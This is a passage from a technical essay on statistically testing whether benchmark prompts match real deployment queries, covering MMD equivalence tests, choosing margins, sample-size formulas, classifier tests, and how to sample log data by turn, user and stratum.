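Testing mean scores requires someone to score the deployed responses, which may be expensive, and it covers only the scores tested. An evaluator who wants to show that the prompts themselves match needs an upper limit on the distance between them. A classifier test can't provide one, because its accuracy gives only a lower limit on total variation distance. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* derives an upper limit for MMD:

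1. Calculate the MMD between the benchmark prompts and the deployment prompts, including each prompt's comparison with itself so that the result is never negative.
2. Resample the benchmark prompts with replacement and calculate the MMD between the resample and the original sample. Do the same for the deployment prompts, and add the two values.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and take the 95th percentile of the sums as an allowance for sampling error.
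4. Add the allowance to the MMD from step 1. If the total is below the margin, declare a match.

This works because MMD obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between the two true distributions is at most the distance between the two samples plus the distance from each sample to its own distribution. If the evaluator treats the benchmark as a fixed list, the benchmark has no sampling error, so its part of step 2 drops out.

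Shuffling the labels, as in the ordinary MMD test, would not give a valid cut-off. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, explain that shuffling requires prompts from the two sets to be interchangeable, and they are not if the distributions differ. A normal approximation gives more power but can declare too many false matches when the margin is small. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* found that the resampling method controlled false matches on images of the handwritten digit 1 with some 3s mixed in, but the normal approximation did not.

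Zhou, Peng and colleagues use a different null hypothesis, that the distance is at most some tolerance, and suggest reading a failure to reject as "within tolerance". Their test stops trivial differences from causing rejections in large samples. But with a small sample, the test could fail to reject even when the distance is large, so a failure to reject doesn't show that the distance is within tolerance. An evaluator who wants to claim a match should use the null hypothesis that the distance exceeds the tolerance.

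### Choosing the margin

The margin should be based on the decision that depends on the score. If a company will deploy a model only if it passes at least 75% of real queries, and the benchmark score is 78.2%, an error of more than 3.2 points could reverse the decision. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* used a margin of three points on a 100-point scale, partly because human annotators typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used five percentage points to compare eight models with similar results, because the gap between them and another group was 30 to 48 points. A five-point margin would be too wide for choosing between two models whose scores differ by two points. Both papers also report results for other margins, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

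For a test on prompts, the evaluator has to convert the tolerable score error into a distance. If the model responds to each prompt in the same way in both settings, a total variation distance of at most 0.03 guarantees a gap of at most three points for any score between 0 and 1. If the prompts differ only in their mix of the five categories, whose pass rates span 40 points, a distance of up to 0.03 / 0.40 = 0.075 keeps the gap within three points.

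The conversion for MMD uses its definition as the largest difference in means over a class of functions whose norm is at most 1. The norm is a measure of a function's size and roughness. Let f(x) be the model's expected score on prompt x. If f has a finite norm ‖f‖, then

|E_D[f] − E_B[f]| ≤ ‖f‖ × MMD

so the margin for MMD is the tolerable error divided by ‖f‖. In the five-category example, with the kernel that matches on category, ‖f‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pass rates. Subtracting the same number from every pass rate leaves the gap in scores unchanged, so the evaluator can first subtract 70 points from each. That gives 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.1, and a norm of 0.316. For a tolerable error of three points, the margin is 0.03 / 0.316 = 0.095.

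In that example, the actual MMD between the benchmark and the deployment is 0.308, over three times the margin. At that distance, the inequality allows a gap of up to 9.7 points; the true gap is seven. For a deployment that did match, 1,000 queries and a fixed benchmark would give a sampling allowance of about 0.044, so the estimated MMD would have to be below about 0.051 for the test to show a match.

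With embeddings, nobody knows the norm of f. The evaluator can estimate it by predicting scores from embeddings, but f may not belong to the class, for instance if prompts with nearly the same embedding get very different scores. The evaluator can't use total variation distance instead, because a small MMD doesn't guarantee a small total variation distance, although the converse holds (*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, 2023). A margin for MMD on embeddings therefore depends on the assumption that prompts with similar embeddings get similar scores.

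Zhou, Peng and colleagues suggest taking the margin from a reference pair of data sets. An evaluator might use the distance between an earlier benchmark and a deployment where its scores proved accurate. But they found that even when pairs have the same MMD, a test can tell the two sets apart more easily if the items within each set are more alike. They therefore divide MMD² by 4K − S_B − S_D, where K is the kernel's maximum value and S_B and S_D are the average similarities within the two sets. This increases the distance for sets of similar items, which helps when the reference pair is more or less varied than the pair under test.

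The distance between two samples of real data is another useful reference. In ThreadBench, the average Cliff's delta between two random samples of 150 real threads was between 0.036 and 0.059 for every metric and subject, so we can't expect a simulator to score much lower with samples of that size. The real-user baselines of Mehri and colleagues serve the same purpose.

Random halves of one log differ only by sampling noise, which shrinks as the samples grow. Comparing successive months also captures real changes in what users ask. If two months of traffic differ by an MMD of 0.06, there is little point in bringing a benchmark within 0.02 of the first month. This distance helps show how much effort is worthwhile, but an error of the same size may still be too large. If the model's score normally varies by five points from month to month, a fixed benchmark won't be enough for a company that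 can tolerate only three.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* also proposes choosing the smallest margin at which the test would have a given power, such as 80%, if the two distributions were identical. This helps check whether a planned sample is large enough, but it is a poor basis for claiming a match because the margin widens as the sample shrinks. In the five-category example, with a fixed benchmark and 50 deployment queries, the margin would be about 0.35. The actual MMD of 0.308 falls within that margin, so the two distributions would count as equivalent even though the benchmark overstates the deployment score by seven points.

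### Harmless rewordings

*Testing for LLM response differences* addresses test rejections caused by trivial differences in wording. It compares two versions of a question about whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, one with full stops in his initials and one without. A small Llama model answered "yes" to one version 87.0% of the time and to the other 94.8% of the time. With 168,700 responses to each, the p-value was close to zero. The paper calls such a result statistically but not operationally significant.

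Its remedy is to widen the null hypothesis. The user lists rewordings that should not matter, and the model answers a sample of them many times. The null hypothesis is that the new question's rate of "yes" answers lies within the range of rates for the rewordings. The test rejects this if the new question's estimated rate is far enough from the nearest estimated rate among the sampled rewordings. In the Fisher example, this greatly reduced rejections when only the initials changed, but the test could still detect a difference when the question called Fisher a geneticist or a eugenicist. The method so far handles only yes-or-no responses. The experiment took about 20 million prompts, 100 hours on one graphics processor and $200.

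Under the wider null hypothesis, a test on a large sample no longer rejects because of a full stop, but a test on a small sample can still fail to reject, however large the difference is. A rewording that keeps the meaning may also still change the score an evaluator reports. If users write "R.A." and the benchmark writes "RA", the benchmark's rate of "yes" answers is off by almost eight points.

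Some studies edit one detail of a prompt and attribute any change in the response to that detail. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases as a baseline for such studies. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence.

Yang and colleagues then revisited a study of how language models advise patients, with 100 patient descriptions, three questions about each, four kinds of edit and two Llama models. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the writing more uncertain or more colourful. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than resampling the same prompt did. In 12 of those 14, the change was not significantly larger than the change from paraphrasing.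 They tried to make the paraphrases change as many words as the edits did, because paraphrases that change more words also change more answers.

The two comparisons used different statistics, and the paraphrase test was structurally more demanding, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to two. The sample was also small, and Yang and colleagues warn that their null results mean the effects were indistinguishable from those of paraphrasing, not that there were no effects. The method can detect strong effects, though. When asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time after the gender was swapped, and the larger model did so 96% of the time.

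A paraphrase baseline is most useful for finding why responses differ. If an evaluator rewrites benchmark prompts in the style of real users and the answers change, paraphrasing the same prompts without changing their style shows how much of the change is due to style. The baseline is less useful for deciding whether a benchmark score carries over to deployment. Paraphrasing might change 14% of the answers but leave the average score the same, if as many answers become right as become wrong. Or it might lower the average by five points, in which case the benchmark score would be five points too high for users who phrase things that way.

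### Matching for a purpose

Since a benchmark can't match a deployment in every respect, it seems reasonable to require a match only on the scores that matter for a decision. Differences that don't affect those scores may be unimportant even if they are easy to detect. In ThreadBench, the earlier simulator OASIS failed nearly every metric, but in 61.1% of pairs most human judges didn't pick out the real discussion. A developer who only needs threads that look real to readers could accept differences that would make the simulator unsuitable for research on how discussions develop.

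However, a match on the chosen scores can hide serious failures. In the five-category example, the model passes 60% of the harmful requests, which make up 2% of the traffic. If it failed all of them in deployment, its average score would drop by only 1.2 points, well inside a three-point margin. The evaluator can set a separate margin for harmful requests, but only after identifying them as a separate risk.

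Matching scores for one model may also not mean matching scores for the next. Suppose a deployment has no writing requests, 50% coding and 40% factual questions, with the other shares as in the benchmark. The current model averages 78.2% in both settings because the effects of the extra coding and factual questions cancel out. If a new model differs only in passing 95% of writing requests instead of 80%, its benchmark score rises to 81.2% but its deployment score stays at 78.2%. A close match between the prompt distributions would protect against this, since the bound on total variation distance holds for every model and every score.

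It is better to claim a match only on named scores, each with its own margin, and to use broader tests to look for what those scores miss. If the claim is that every named score is within its margin, each equivalence test can use the 5% level without a Bonferroni correction, because the claim requires every test to pass. The evaluator should also run MMD or a classifier on the prompts and read the real queries that least resemble the benchmark. If the broader test rejects, the match on the named scores still holds, but the queries may reveal a failure that none of those scores measures. The evaluator should then add a score for that failure and test it on fresh queries, since the ones that suggested it are no longer a random sample.

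## How many real queries does a test need?

The number of queries a test needs depends mainly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. For most tests, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number. The usual target is 80% power at the 5% significance level, which still leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. The sample sizes below use that target and assume independent queries. Several queries from one user aren't independent, so they count for less than the same number from different users.

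### A difference in one rate

Suppose a type of prompt has share p₁ in the benchmark and p₂ in the deployment, and the evaluator draws n prompts from each. The standard error (SE) of the difference between the two sample shares is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed difference is more than 1.645 SE. A normally distributed estimate exceeds a cut-off 80% of the time if its true value is 0.842 SE above it. The true difference therefore has to be (1.645 + 0.842) SE, and solving for n gives

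n = (1.645 + 0.842)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a two-sided test, 1.96 replaces 1.645.

The formula works for failure rates as well as shares. Kaur calculates how many prompts an evaluator needs to distinguish a model that gives harmful responses 1% of the time from one that gives them 0.5% of the time. The bracket is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is 6.18 × 595, or about 3,679 prompts a side. A two-sided test needs 4,670. Kaur estimates that eight existing safety test sets, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, have between 15% and 59% power to detect this difference. Detecting a drop from 8% to 4% takes only about 430 prompts a side.

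Detecting a difference of a few percentage points in a common category takes a similar number of prompts. A two-sided test needs about 1,470 prompts in each sample to distinguish a coding share of 40% from one of 35% with 80% power. Seegmiller and Preum used 1,000 prompts per group to compare groups of WildChat prompts. At that size, a test on one such category has 80% power only if the gap is at least about six points.

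### Classifier tests

The calculation for a classifier test is similar. Let the classifier's true accuracy be ½ + ε, and let N be the number of held-out prompts, half from each source. Under the null hypothesis, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), so the cut-off is ½ + 1.645/(2√N). When the classifier really is better than guessing, the standard deviation is √(¼ − ε²)/√N, and the true accuracy has to exceed the cut-off by 0.842 of these. This gives

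N = [(1.645/2 + 0.842 √(¼ − ε²)) / ε]²

which is the power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab solved for N. The evaluator needs about 3,900 held-out prompts if the true accuracy is 52%, 620 if it is 55%, and 150 if it is 60%. These totals cover both sources. If the evaluator trains the classifier on half the data, the same number is also how many queries the deployment has to supply, since half of them go to training.

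An evaluator can also choose the sample size from the total variation distance (TV) between the benchmark prompts and the real queries, instead of from a classifier's accuracy. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) shows that the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2. At a TV of 0.10, no classifier can beat 55%, so this kind of test needs at least 620 held-out prompts. A classifier with 52.5% accuracy, which is only half as far above chance, needs about 2,470.

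The same paper compares recordings from road tests of self-driving cars. A classifier could tell recordings from different weeks in one region apart with 53.4% accuracy, and recordings from different regions in one week with 66.5%. By the formula, detecting the difference between weeks takes about 1,330 held-out recordings, while detecting the one between regions takes only about 55. Similarly, an evaluator comparing successive months of traffic will probably need more data than one comparing two groups of users who differ a lot.

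The formula treats the classifier's accuracy as fixed, but accuracy depends on the training data. Suppose an evaluator with 1,000 prompts trains a classifier on 500 and it reaches 55% accuracy. The test on the other 500 has 72% power. Training on 800 might raise accuracy to 56%, but power would fall to 52% because only 200 prompts would be left for the test. Accuracy would have to reach almost 58% to make up for the smaller test set.

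An evaluator may also want to ignore trivial differences by testing whether accuracy exceeds, say, 52.5% instead of 50%. *Deep Learning-Based Estimation and Goodness-of-Fit for Large-Scale Confirmatory Item Factor Analysis* (2021) simulated this test with a true accuracy near 55%, and the power was close to what the formula predicted. At that accuracy, the test needs about 2,460 held-out prompts, four times as many as a test against 50%, because the gap to detect is half as large.

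### Many categories

A test needs few queries when there are only a handful of categories and the shift is large. In the five-category example, where the total variation distance is 0.25, a chi-squared test has 80% power with about 58 prompts from each source. If the deployment were closer to the benchmark, with 35% coding, 22% writing and 11% advice, the distance would be 0.05 and the test would need about 1,320 prompts from each.

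The number of categories matters too. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how the sample size has to grow. Let k be the number of categories and e a distance. To tell identical distributions from ones at least e apart, and be right two times out of three, an evaluator needs a number of queries from each side proportional to

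max(k^(2/3) / e^(4/3), k^(1/2) / e²)

No test can do better in the worst case, except by a constant factor. The formula leaves that constant out, so it shows how the cost grows but doesn't give an exact sample size. (Chan and colleagues measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences in shares, which is twice the total variation distance. This only changes the constant.)

At e = 0.1, the formula's two terms for 50 categories are 292 and 707, so it gives the larger, 707. For a million categories, the terms are about 215,000 and 100,000, so it gives 215,000. That is only about 300 times as many queries for 20,000 times as many categories.

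To get an idea of the constant, suppose a benchmark has 50 equally common categories, and half of them are 20% more common in deployment while the other half are 20% less common. The total variation distance is 0.1, and a chi-squared test needs about 1,500 prompts from each source for 80% power, roughly double the formula's 707. Lowering the chance of error also requires more prompts. The rates in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) imply that cutting it from a third to 1% multiplies the k^(2/3) term by about 1.6 and the k^(1/2) term by about two.

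It may seem surprising that 215,000 queries could be enough for a million categories, most of which would never appear in the sample. Estimating every category's share would take a number of queries proportional to k/e², or 100 million. But the evaluator doesn't need to know the shares to test whether they are equal. Chan and colleagues use the statistic

Z = Σ [(X − Y)² − X − Y] / (X + Y)

where X and Y are the numbers of benchmark and deployment prompts in a category, and the sum runs over the categories that appear. A category that appears only once adds nothing. One that appears twice adds 1 if both prompts come from the same set, and subtracts 1 if there is one from each. When the shares are equal, these two outcomes are equally likely and cancel on average. When the shares differ, same-set repeats are more common and Z tends to be positive. The test only needs enough queries to produce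 repeats, which happen surprisingly early, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

### The cost of proving closeness

A large Z is evidence that two distributions differ. Showing that they are close takes many more queries when there are many categories. *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples* (Bhattacharya and Valiant, 2015) compares the two tasks. If the evaluator already knows the benchmark's shares exactly, distinguishing an identical deployment from one at a total variation distance of at least 0.45 takes a number of queries proportional to √k. Under the same assumption, distinguishing a deployment within 0.05 of the benchmark from one at least 0.45 away takes a number proportional to k/log k, which is nearly linear in k. For a million categories, again leaving out constants, that is 1,000 queries for the first task and 72,000 for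 the second.

Counting repeats no longer works because a small difference in a few common categories can produce as many extra repeats within the same set as a large difference spread over thousands of rare categories. To rule out the large difference, the evaluator needs information about most of the rare categories.

A test needs still more queries when the gap between the distances it should accept and those it should detect is narrower. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* shows that, with k categories, accepting distances up to a while still detecting distances of e or more adds a term of at least the order of (k/log k) × max(a/e², (a/e²)²) to the number of queries needed. With a = 0.05 and e = 0.1, this term is about 320 for 50 categories, less than the 707 queries the evaluator already needed. For a million categories, it is about 1.8 million.

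At these rates, no test could collect enough queries to certify a match over all possible text. Gao and colleagues note that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that users often generate 250 tokens at a time. There are about 10^1,277 possible texts of that length, so k/log k is more than 10^1,273 queries. That number overstates the problem, because nearly all of those texts are gibberish that nobody would send. But even if users chose evenly among only a trillion prompts, k/log k would be about 36 billion queries, and WildChat has a million.

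An evaluator can get around this by assuming that similar prompts behave alike, as a margin for MMD on embeddings does, or by making a narrower claim. Showing that an average score matches is quite affordable. If the benchmark score of 78.2% is exact, the margin is θ and the deployment's true score is the same, the number of queries is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.782 × 0.218 / θ²

The figure 1.282 replaces 0.842 because the estimate can miss the margin on either side, so each side gets half of the 20% chance of failure. For a margin of three points, n is about 1,620. With only 1,000 queries, a benchmark whose score exactly matched the deployment score would pass the equivalence test 49% of the time. If the deployment score were one point lower, the evaluator would need about 2,700 queries.

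### The limit set by the benchmark's size

A company may have millions of logged queries but a benchmark of only 500 prompts. If the evaluator treats those prompts as a sample, their own sampling error limits the test, however many logs there are. The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to 1/m + 1/n, for m benchmark prompts and n deployment queries. Two sets of equal size h would give 2/h. Setting these equal gives

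h = 2 / (1/m + 1/n)

which is the harmonic mean of m and n. As n grows without limit, h approaches 2m, so unlimited logs and a 500-prompt benchmark are worth the same as 1,000 prompts on each side. The table applies this to a benchmark with 40% coding prompts and a deployment with 35%.

| Deployment queries | Equivalent equal sets | Power to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 a side | 37% |
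| 2,000 | 800 a side | 54% |
| 5,000 | 909 a side | 59% |
| 50,000 | 990 a side | 62% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 a side | 63% |

Even with unlimited logs, the test would not reach 80% power for this five-point gap. The smallest gap it could detect with that power is about six points.

Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, show that the same harmonic mean applies to MMD. When the two distributions match, unlimited data on one side at most halves the spread of the MMD² estimate, but the extra data can still raise power considerably. When they compared two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and the much smaller CIFAR-10.1, their test had 67% power with equal numbers from each and 99.9% with eight times as many from CIFAR-10. Some of the gain came from using the extra images to train the kernel, since using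 them for training alone raised power from 61% to 82%. An evaluator with a small benchmark can therefore gain power by keeping the surplus logs instead of discarding them to make the two sets equal.

A small benchmark also limits how finely the evaluator can divide the prompts. Bhattacharya and Valiant's results imply that the benchmark and deployment samples each need at least on the order of √k/e² prompts, even with unlimited data in the other sample. At e = 0.1 and ignoring the constant, 500 benchmark prompts allow at most about 25 categories.

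The limit does not apply if the evaluator treats the benchmark as a fixed list. About 740 deployment queries would then give 80% power to detect the five-point gap.

### A bound on every test

The number of samples also limits how well any test can detect a difference. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, a study of whether evaluators can tell from a model's outputs that someone has altered the deployed system, for example by changing its system prompt. The original and altered systems receive prompts from the same distribution, so the total variation distance ε between their prompt–response pairs is the distance between their response distributions, averaged over prompts. A test's advantage is the probability that it reports an alteration when there is one, minus the probability that it reports one when there isn't. With N independent samples,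 the advantage is at most Nε.

With one sample, the probability that the test reports an alteration differs by at most ε between the original and altered systems, by the definition of total variation distance. If we replace N samples from the original system one at a time with samples from the altered one, each replacement changes that probability by at most ε, so all N change it by at most Nε. This holds whether the judge is a formula, a person or a language model.

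The bound also applies to a benchmark with a known distribution and N queries from a deployment. A test with a 5% false rejection rate and 80% power has an advantage of 0.75, so it needs at least 0.75/ε queries, where ε is the difference between the deployment and the benchmark. If ε is zero, no number of queries is enough. If ε is 0.0001, for instance because something affects one query in 10,000, the test needs at least 7,500 queries.

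Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee that a test will work. At a distance of 0.10, the bound is only eight queries, but the classifier test needs at least 620 held-out prompts. Su and colleagues also prove that a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² is enough, by counting how often the samples fall in the event whose probability differs most between the two systems. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, their proof gives about 740 samples. However, the proof assumes that the tester knows which event to count. An evaluator usually has to find it first, for example by training a classifier, which takes more data.

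The number of queries needed comes close to the bound when one setting contains something the other never does. Suppose 0.1% of deployment queries include a type of attachment that a fixed benchmark lacks. Seeing one such query proves that the two differ. A sample of 1,609 deployment queries has an 80% chance of including one, compared with the bound's minimum of 750 queries.

### A pilot study for MMD

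The sample size for an MMD test depends on the embedding and kernel, so the evaluator has to estimate it from data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, give an approximate formula for n prompts a side:

power ≈ Φ(√n × MMD²/σ − r/(√n × σ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, r is the cut-off for n × MMD², and σ²/n is the approximate variance of the MMD² estimate when the distributions differ. In the five-category example, with the kernel that matches on category, MMD² is 0.095, σ is about 0.405 and r is about 2.37. Power reaches 80% at about 50 prompts a side. For the smaller shift, to 35% coding, MMD² is 0.0038 and the test needs about 1,340 prompts a side for the same power, close to the chi-squared figure.

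An evaluator can plan the test as follows:

1. Draw a pilot sample of 100 to 200 prompts from each side and embed them. If there are several candidate kernels, pick the one with the largest estimated MMD²/σ.
2. Estimate MMD² and σ with that kernel. Shuffle the labels, take the 95th percentile of the shuffled MMD² values and multiply it by the number of pilot prompts per side to get r.
3. Decide on the smallest difference that matters, and adjust the estimates to it. For example, if only a fifth of the traffic were as unusual as the pilot's deployment queries and the rest matched the benchmark, MMD² would be 1/25 as large and σ roughly a fifth as large.
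4. Solve the formula for n, collect that many new prompts from each side, and run the test on those alone.

The final test needs new data because reusing the pilot data would require choosing the kernel again after every shuffle, as Liu, Xu and colleagues point out.

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of MMD². With 100 prompts a side in the five-category example, the standard error is about 0.04. An estimate one standard error too high would suggest 32 prompts a side, and one too low by the same amount would suggest 107. Planning from the low end of the MMD² range is safer because it leads to a larger sample. If the pilot's MMD² is close to zero or negative, the evaluator can instead create a difference of known size by mixing some clearly different prompts into one side, then choose a sample size that can detect it.

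### Sample sizes by purpose

| Purpose | Difference or margin | Approximate sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one category's share | 40% against 35% | 1,470 a side, or 740 deployment queries if the benchmark is a fixed list |
| Compare two low rates | 1% against 0.5% | 3,679 a side (one-sided test) |
| Compare the mix of five categories | Distance of 0.25 or 0.05 | 58 or 1,320 a side |
| Compare the mix of 50 equally common categories | Distance of 0.10 | 1,500 a side |
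| Find any difference with a classifier | True accuracy of 60%, 55% or 52% | 150, 620 or 3,900 held-out prompts in total, plus training data |
| Find any difference with MMD | Smallest MMD² that matters | Estimate from a pilot of 100 to 200 a side |
| Show that an average score matches | Within 3 points, when the true gap is 0 or 1 point | 1,620 or 2,700 deployment queries |
| Show that shares of a million categories are close | Within 0.05, against at least 0.45 | Of the order of 72,000 deployment queries |
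| Show a match over all possible text | Any useful margin | Not feasible |

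## How should real queries be sampled, and how often?

The sample sizes in the previous section depend on every query being an independent random draw from the deployment. To get such draws from a log, the evaluator has to decide what to draw, from which traffic, and how to handle users who appear many times.

### Turns, conversations and users

An evaluator can sample turns (one user message and the response to it), conversations or users, and the choice changes which population the sample describes. Suppose a service has 900 casual users and 100 developers. Each month, every casual user holds two conversations of two turns each, and every developer holds 20 conversations of ten turns each. The developers ask only about code, and the casual users never do.

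| Unit | Casual users | Developers | Share about coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Conversation | 1,800 | 2,000 | 53% |
| Turn | 3,600 | 20,000 | 85% |

If half of a benchmark's prompts were about coding, that share would be close to coding's share of this service's conversations but far from its share of turns. The right unit to sample depends on the claim. The evaluator should sample turns to estimate how often the model gives a bad response, and users to estimate how many people ever get one.

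In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed earlier ChatGPT conversations with a new OpenAI model to forecast how often it would misbehave. They wanted a rate per turn, so they sampled user turns uniformly at random. Seegmiller and Preum used only the first prompt of each WildChat conversation. First prompts are easier to compare with single-prompt benchmarks, but they leave out follow-ups such as "make it shorter". In the example above, first prompts make up only 16% of turns.

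Mixing up units can make a result impossible to interpret. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot. It reports that four of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, that number could be anywhere from four to 20. The rate of harmful responses is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses.

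An evaluator can convert between units with weights, but at a price. Drawing one turn from each of the service's 1,000 users gives every user the same influence. To estimate a rate per turn, the evaluator has to weight each draw by the number of turns that its user sent, which is 4 or 200. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would carry as much information, is roughly

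n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each draw. Here it is only 139, so it is much better to draw turns directly.

### Eligible traffic

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which stay out of a user's chat history), employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other software calls the models. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process. They note that their estimates best represent the conversations left after this filtering.

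We can calculate how much an exclusion might matter. Let c be the excluded share of traffic, P_in the distribution of the traffic that remains and P_out that of the excluded traffic. The full deployment is a mixture of the two:

P_D = (1 − c) P_in + c P_out

Subtracting P_in from both sides gives P_D − P_in = c (P_out − P_in), and therefore

TV(P_D, P_in) = c × TV(P_out, P_in) ≤ c

The distance is exactly c when no excluded prompt also appears in the remaining traffic. This holds when all prompts with attachments are excluded and the evaluator counts the attachment as part of the prompt, because no remaining prompt has an attachment.

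A larger sample does not reduce this error. Suppose 10% of traffic is ineligible, and the model passes 80% of eligible queries but 50% of the others. Sampling only eligible traffic then overstates the model's overall pass rate by 0.10 × 30 = 3 percentage points.

A large mismatch can still be shown when some traffic is excluded. If the total variation distance between the benchmark and the eligible traffic is at least 0.25 and the excluded share c is 0.10, the distance to the full deployment is at least 0.15. A close match is harder to show. When 10% of the traffic is missing, nobody can show that a benchmark is within 0.03 of the deployment without some assumption about the excluded traffic.

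Some exclusions only narrow the claim, as when a study of consumer ChatGPT use leaves out the API. But Temporary Chats and users who opted out are part of consumer use, so excluding them leaves a gap in the sample, and people may well save their most sensitive questions for a temporary chat. A company can count excluded turns without reading them, so it can at least report c for each exclusion.

### Strata, duplicates and bots

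A uniform sample contains few examples of anything rare. In the five-category example, 1,000 deployment queries would include about 20 harmful requests, and the pass rate on those would have a standard error of 11 points. The evaluator can take a stratified sample instead, by dividing the traffic into groups (strata), drawing a chosen number from each and weighting the results by the groups' shares of traffic. With 200 harmful requests and 800 others, the estimate of the overall pass rate is

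0.02 × (pass rate on harmful requests) + 0.98 × (pass rate on the others)

The standard error for harmful requests falls to 3.5 points, while the standard error for the overall pass rate rises only from 1.4 to 1.6 points. A classifier usually has to sort the traffic into groups before sampling. Its mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as each group is weighted by the share of traffic the classifier assigned to it.

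Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for very rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a uniform sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

An ordinary permutation test doesn't work on a stratified sample. This one has ten times too many harmful requests, so it would differ from the benchmark even if the deployment queries matched it. The evaluator can correct this by keeping all 800 of the other queries and a random 16 of the harmful ones, which restores the harmful requests' 2% share.

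Removing duplicates also changes the distribution. Seegmiller and Preum kept only unique prompts, which makes sense for training data. But if 500 of 10,000 messages are the same greeting and the rest are all different, removing duplicates leaves one greeting among 9,501 messages and moves the distribution by about 0.05 in total variation distance. Repeats from different users reflect what people ask, so the evaluator should keep them. A message that the user's software sent twice after a network error is one request, so the evaluator can drop the copy.

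Bots are harder to handle. Among the high-volume users in WildChat, Seegmiller and Preum found templated, repetitive prompts, such as one asking for a very short reply to "{message}" to send in a discussion. The model answers these prompts too, so they belong in an estimate of its overall behaviour but not in an estimate of what people experience. Before seeing any results, the evaluator should choose a rule for excluding accounts, such as a limit on messages per hour, and then report results with and without the excluded accounts.

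### Several queries from one user

Queries from one person tend to resemble each other, and an evaluator can calculate how much information this costs. Suppose each user in the sample contributes m queries, and any two queries from the same user have correlation r in whatever the evaluator is measuring, such as whether the query is about coding. If a single value has variance σ², the sum of one user's values has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². For independent queries it would be mσ². The ratio of the two is called the design effect:

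1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of queries divided by the design effect. Kaur calculates that with r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of ten and 3.4 for clusters of 25. This means 1,000 queries in clusters of 25 are equivalent to only about 290 independent ones.

For topics, r could be much higher than 0.1. Suppose 40% of queries are about coding. Two independent queries would both be about coding 16% of the time. If two queries from the same user are both about coding 28% of the time, then r = (0.28 − 0.16) / (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.5, and the design effect for clusters of ten is 5.5. An evaluator who needs 740 independent queries to detect a five-point gap in the coding share would then need 4,070 queries, from 407 users. Collecting more queries from the same people hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of users divided by r,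 which is 200 for 100 users at r = 0.5.

When some users send far more queries than others, m should be averaged over queries rather than over users. In the service with 900 casual users and 100 developers, the mean number of turns per user is 23.6 when averaged over users, but 170 when averaged over turns. If the evaluator takes every turn from each user and r is 0.1, the design effect is 17.9. Using the average over users would incorrectly give 3.3.

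Only queries in the sample count towards m. A thousand turns drawn at random from a service with millions of users will seldom include two from the same person, so the correction will be tiny. The correction matters more for small deployments and for logs from a few volunteers. Kucia and Gawlik's 322 questions came from 89 students, and at r = 0.1 they would be equivalent to about 255 independent questions.

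The design effect corrects the variance, and Kaur warns against using the effective sample size in an exact binomial interval, which is defined only for a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model is more suitable because it includes the correlation directly. Kaur's template for reporting safety tests includes the unit, the correlation and the effective sample size.

**Permutation tests.** Clustering also causes false rejections when the evaluator shuffles labels one prompt at a time. In the real data, all of a user's queries are in the deployment sample, so a few users with unusual interests can make it differ from the benchmark. Shuffling spreads those queries over both samples, where their effects largely cancel. The statistic therefore varies less across shuffles than across real samples, and the cut-off is too low. Suppose the evaluator compares one category's share of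 independent benchmark prompts with its share of an equal number of deployment queries, which come in clusters of ten. A test meant to falsely reject 5% of the time would do so about 10% of the time if the correlation within clusters is r = 0.1, and about 28% of the time if r = 0.5.

If the evaluator shuffles whole users instead, the shuffled data keep the same clusters as the real data. This method is exactly valid when both sides consist of similar clusters, as in a comparison of two months of traffic with different users. It is only approximate when the benchmark's prompts are independent, because a single prompt and a batch of ten related queries aren't interchangeable. The evaluator can then draw turns at random and keep at most one per user, which discards very few of the drawn turns in a large service.

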